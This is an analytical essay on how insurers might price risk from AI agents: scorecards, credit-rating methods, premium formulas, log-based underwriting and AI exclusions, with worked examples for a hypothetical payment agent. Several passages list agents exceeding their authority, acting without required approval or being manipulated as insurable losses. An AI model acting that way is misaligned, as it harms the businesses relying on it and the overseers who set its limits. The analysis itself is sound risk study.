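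The framework's example of a transaction agent scores 15, which puts it in Tier 2. It gets 1 point for action authority, the score for agents that read or advise, even though the framework describes transaction agents as executing payments. The framework acknowledges that different users may score the same agent differently, and a score of 3 for action authority would move this one to Tier 3.

The tiers are also very uneven. An agent reaches Tier 1 only if it scores 1 on every dimension. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of scores, one leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2, and the remaining 99% lead to Tier 3. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the framework's seven examples is in Tier 1 and four are in Tier 3. An agent with one high score gets the same grade, Tier 3, as an agent with twelve. This is meant to stop low scores from hiding a serious weakness,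 but it makes Tier 3 a poor guide to how the agents in it compare.

The grade also can't be converted into a probability of failure. An agent that fails once per million payments has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a year if it makes ten payments, and a 31% chance if it makes 365,000. It would be in Tier 3 either way, because no dimension counts exposure. The 90 days without a loss don't affect the score, and ten losses wouldn't either. The tier is useful for deciding which controls an agent needs, but an insurer can't calculate a premium from it.

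### What credit ratings offer

Credit rating agencies also sort borrowers into grades, but they count how many borrowers in each grade default within one year, five years and so on. Investors can use these counts to estimate roughly how likely a borrower in a given grade is to default. A rater of agents could do the same by following many agents in each tier and publishing their losses, along with the exposure over which those losses occurred.

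The agencies also use separate scales for short and long periods. Standard & Poor's generally rates debts due within a year on a scale from A-1 to D, and longer debts on a scale from AAA to D. A company with plenty of cash but too much debt may be safe for the coming year and risky over the next ten years. An agent could likewise have a good 30-day grade and a poor one-year grade. With the loose prior from the previous section, the payment agent's risk of failure was 7% over a month and 41% over a year, and a single letter grade can't represent both.

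Credit analysts also distinguish between point-in-time and through-the-cycle ratings. A point-in-time rating reflects current conditions, so it worsens in a recession. A through-the-cycle rating is meant to reflect the borrower's strength over good and bad years. Suppose the payment agent has a 2% chance of failure in a quiet month and a 30% chance in a month when a fraud gang targets the company, which happens in one month out of ten. The average is 4.8% a month. The point-in-time figure of 2% is the better forecast for a month known to be quiet, but assuming that every month is quiet puts the yearly risk at 22%, far below the roughly 45% that the average gives.

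Banks also have to estimate default rates for groups of borrowers that have never defaulted. Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche proposed a method for this in 2005, in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*. It assumes only that the bank has ranked its grades correctly, so that borrowers in grade A are no riskier than those in B, and those in B no riskier than those in C. Grade A's default rate would be highest if all three grades were equally risky, so the bank can use the clean records of all its borrowers to calculate a plausible upper bound for A. For B it uses the records of borrowers in B and C, and for C only those in C.

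If none of a bank's *n* borrowers default, the 95% upper bound on the probability of default is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the exact form of the rule of three. The table applies it to a bank with 800 borrowers and no defaults in a year. The last column assumes a 12% correlation between the values of borrowers' assets, because they partly depend on the same economy.

| Grade | Borrowers in grade | Borrowers used for the bound | Upper bound if independent | Upper bound with shared economy |
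|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% |

On their own, the 100 borrowers in grade A would give a bound of about 3%, and using the ranking lowers it by a factor of eight. Accounting for the economy that borrowers share then raises it by a factor of 3.5. The choice of confidence level matters as much, since at 50% confidence the bound for grade A is only 0.09% if borrowers are treated as independent.

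The payment agent's company could grade its payments the same way. Suppose that 80,000 of the 90,000 payments were small ones to established suppliers, 9,000 were larger ones, and 1,000 went to new accounts. The bounds would be one failure per 30,000 for the first group, one per 3,300 for the second and one per 330 for the third. An insurer could use the method to grade whole agents, but only if it had good reason to trust the ranking. Nobody has yet checked whether agents in a scorecard's lower tiers lose less money.

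Agent ratings do not use the separate time scales either. The TrustX scorecard has no rating period and calls for a new assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. AIUC-1 comes closer because certified agents must pass tests every quarter, but that schedule sets how long the evidence remains valid. The certificate does not estimate losses over the next three months.

### A premium formula without loss data

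In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing agents:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

The table fills it in with invented values for the payment agent. The severity is the average loss given earlier for a tail index of 1.2 and a cap of $100,000 per payment.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
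| Severity | Average loss per failure | $28,500 |
| Probability | Failures per payment | 1 in 1 million |
| Exposure | Payments in the policy year | 365,000 |
| System | Adjustment for design and safeguards | 0.9 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the line of business | 1.2 |
| Accumulation | Loading for losses shared by many customers | 1.5 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | 20% |

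The first three terms give an expected loss of about $10,400 a year, and the others roughly double it to a premium of $21,000. But the premium depends on the estimated failure rate, and the agent's record is also compatible with a rate of one in 30,000, which would raise the premium to about $700,000.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to estimate this probability from tests until they have enough claims. Performance evaluations would simulate the agent's normal work and count its failures. These tests measure the customer's current system, whereas claims data describe an average of other customers' past systems. This is an advantage for common failures, but the sample is again too small for rare ones, because 1,000 simulated payments without a failure are consistent with up to about 1,100 failures a year.

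To estimate severity, they would use red-team tests and past incidents, including the cost of similar mistakes by people. They say red teaming can show the upper end of the possible losses. It can show that a large loss is possible, but if a red team fails to extract more than $200,000 from the payment agent, a more skilled attacker may still succeed. A hard limit on payments is much better evidence of the maximum loss.

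Insurers would measure exposure by actual use, such as the number of requests an agent sends to its model. Model providers could supply this data automatically, much as devices in cars report mileage to motor insurers. They could also report which model version a customer uses and how often the customer's agent takes high-impact actions, which would help an insurer notice when the agent changes.

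The system adjustment would lower premiums for agents with better safeguards. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. The sector adjustment would make an agent in finance more expensive to insure than the same agent managing a shop's stock. Insurers would have to avoid charging twice for the same risk, since a payment agent's severity already reflects that it handles money.

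Trout and colleagues are least certain about accumulation. They think the risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow as companies come to depend on a few model providers. The formula has no separate term for the capital an insurer must hold against one very large loss at a single customer. It would therefore give two agents with the same average loss the same premium, even if one had a much heavier tail.

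Trout and colleagues suggest setting the adjustments with a points schedule modelled on fire insurance. The Insurance Services Office, which provides standard policy wording and ratings to US insurers, scores each community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5. The score covers emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply. Property insurers charge less where the score is higher. An agent's score could cover how current its safeguards are, how well the company monitors it, how it performs under stress, and how the company governs it.

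As evidence that such schedules work, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That estimate supports better building codes, but it doesn't show how well a points score predicts losses. Fire insurers can check their scores against a long history of claims, but the first schedule for agents would have to rely on expert judgment for its weights. A ten-point difference might therefore mean a large difference in risk or none.

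### Estimating losses from agents' logs

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes trace-economic underwriting, which prices each task separately based on the customer, the type of task and the trace, which is the log of what the agent did. A single price for every customer of the same product would be wrong for most of them, because the same action can be harmless in a test database and very expensive in a bank's live system.

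The method first sorts each action in the log into a class, such as reading, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on five dimensions: how irreversible it is, how far damage could spread, how uncertain the outcome is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other four, so an action that only reads data scores zero. A score for the whole task combines the average action with the worst ones, and a formula with two adjustable parameters converts it into a probability *p* of a claim. The expected claim is

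*p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

where *S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible that the customer pays first, *C* the policy limit, *ρ* the share of the rest that the customer keeps, and *v* a discount for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent. With a $10,000 deductible, a $1 million limit and a 10% share for the customer, a $150,000 loss would lead to a payment of $126,000 before that discount.

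The paper tests the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and on 1,000 real logs from coding agents, to which it assigns customers and potential losses. On the simulated tasks, a single price for everyone was off by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for the new method. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. This would give them a strong reason to leave, and the insurer would be left with the riskiest customers.

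Better prices did not reduce the losses themselves. On the real logs, the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks fell by 72% only when the method also triggered a review or a restricted environment before a risky action. The method intervened in 18.8% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers intervened in 51.3% to achieve the same reduction. Accurate prices alone did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. It also had to add a charge proportional to the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. With the largest charge, the paper's measure of solvency rose from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

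These results are weak evidence about actual losses because they use no insurer's claims data. The paper takes loss sizes from scenarios based on public incidents and compares its prices with losses generated by its own rules, so the $569 error measures how closely the prices match those rules. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. It presents its results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as premiums an insurer could charge.

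The link between logs and failures was also fairly weak. In 5,000 coding tasks, the score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same logs reached 68%. The method would probably be even worse at detecting the payment agent's worst mistakes, because paying a forged invoice involves the same actions as paying a genuine one. If the amounts were the same, the two payments would get much the same score.

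The paper limits its approach to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and many comparable tasks. The payment agent meets these conditions, but a general-purpose assistant would not. Even for the payment agent, the worst 5% of 1,000 tasks is only 50 tasks, far too few to contain a one-in-a-million loss.

### Exclusions, limits and new policies

While these methods develop, insurers mostly protect themselves through the terms of their policies. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that never mention AI. Many insurers have since tried to remove this exposure. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three standard exclusions that the Insurance Services Office wrote for general liability policies. They remove cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation when generative AI causes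 them. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for such policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

These exclusions would hardly affect the payment agent's direct losses, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage. Broader exclusions could matter more. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* notes that some insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

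Cyber insurance has changed less. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Stewarts, finds that insurers have not yet widely added AI exclusions to cyber policies. A company attacked by someone else's agent may therefore still be covered. However, the cyber policy of the agent's operator doesn't automatically cover damage the agent does to others.

Some insurers now sell cover written for AI. Cowbell will offer a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It covers "AI incidents", which include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or falling victim to manipulation. The policy may pay for money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. A payment on a forged invoice would seem to qualify,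 but it is less clear that a loss would qualify if an agent acting within its authority simply misread an invoice. In early December, the cyber insurer Coalition announced policy additions that confirm and extend its cover for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while the biggest AI companies would like to buy billions of dollars of cover. For the payment agent's company, $50 million might be plenty, and the policy's definitions would matter more than its limit.

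One such definition specifies which agent the policy covers. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. If the company replaced the payment agent's model on day 60 without telling its insurer, the first kind of policy might not cover the new version. This protects the insurer from relying on an outdated track record, but the customer bears the risk of forgetting to report a change.

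Another question is what counts as one loss. Suppose a corrupted supplier record misdirects 200 payments of $8,000 each, and the policy has a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $1 million per loss. The insurer pays nothing if these are 200 separate losses, because each is below the deductible, but it pays $1 million if they are a single loss of $1.6 million. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI insurance policies state in advance which shared causes make several errors count as a single loss.

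They also recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, since these could hit thousands of customers at once. This keeps the insurer solvent but leaves customers uninsured against one of the hardest risks to estimate from their own records. The exclusion is also difficult to enforce. To decide whether the model or the company's own software misdirected a payment, an investigator might have to run the same request on the model alone and check every instruction and document the agent received. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the customer would argue about the cause after the loss.

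### Pricing early and adjusting

Insurers can also limit how long they rely on an assessment. Trout and colleagues propose repeating performance and red-team tests about every quarter and auditing all of a customer's controls once a year. Customers that didn't fix the problems these checks found would pay more or lose their cover. Important changes can still happen between scheduled tests. If an evaluation goes stale after about five weeks, as Zhang and Esposito roughly estimated for one interviewing agent, a quarterly test is out of date for most of the quarter. Retesting after every substantial change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions would be safer but more expensive.

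Whether insurers should sell cover before they have much loss data is disputed. Zhu argues that they can, because cyber insurance matured before extensive claims data existed. Cyber insurers relied at first on scenarios, assessments of each customer's exposure and support from reinsurers, and refined their prices later. Many insurers already cover agents under policies that don't mention AI, so waiting would not remove their exposure. Selling explicit cover would at least let them charge for the risk and collect data on it.

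Trout and colleagues also want insurers to start now, but they would rather base prices on repeated tests than follow the usual plan of offering a little cover and expanding it as loss data improve. They point out that claims can take a year or more to influence prices, while the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. By the time an insurer has learned from its claims, many of its customers will be using different agents.

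The best-performing quarter of cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums than the rest. In 2020, as ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that careful underwriting works. But they sorted the insurers by their results, so luck alone would produce a gap, and the gap would widen in any year with larger losses.

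How fast an insurer can learn depends on the kind of loss. Suppose it covers 1,000 copies of the payment agent, each making 1,000 payments a day and failing once per 100,000 payments. It would see about 300 failures in 30 days. If the failures were independent and customers reported them promptly, the insurer could estimate the failure rate to within about 11%, well before most customers changed their model. For ordinary failures, it could therefore start with a cautious price and correct it within a few months, giving each customer's own record more weight as that record grew.

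A faulty model update can hit all 1,000 customers at once, and pooling them doesn't reduce that risk. If such an event happens once every ten years, the insurer has about a 90% chance of not seeing one in its first year, and its early profits would look the same whether or not it had charged enough for the risk. The insurer can't correct that part of the premium in time by adjusting prices from experience, so it has to limit its total payout for any one shared failure from the start.
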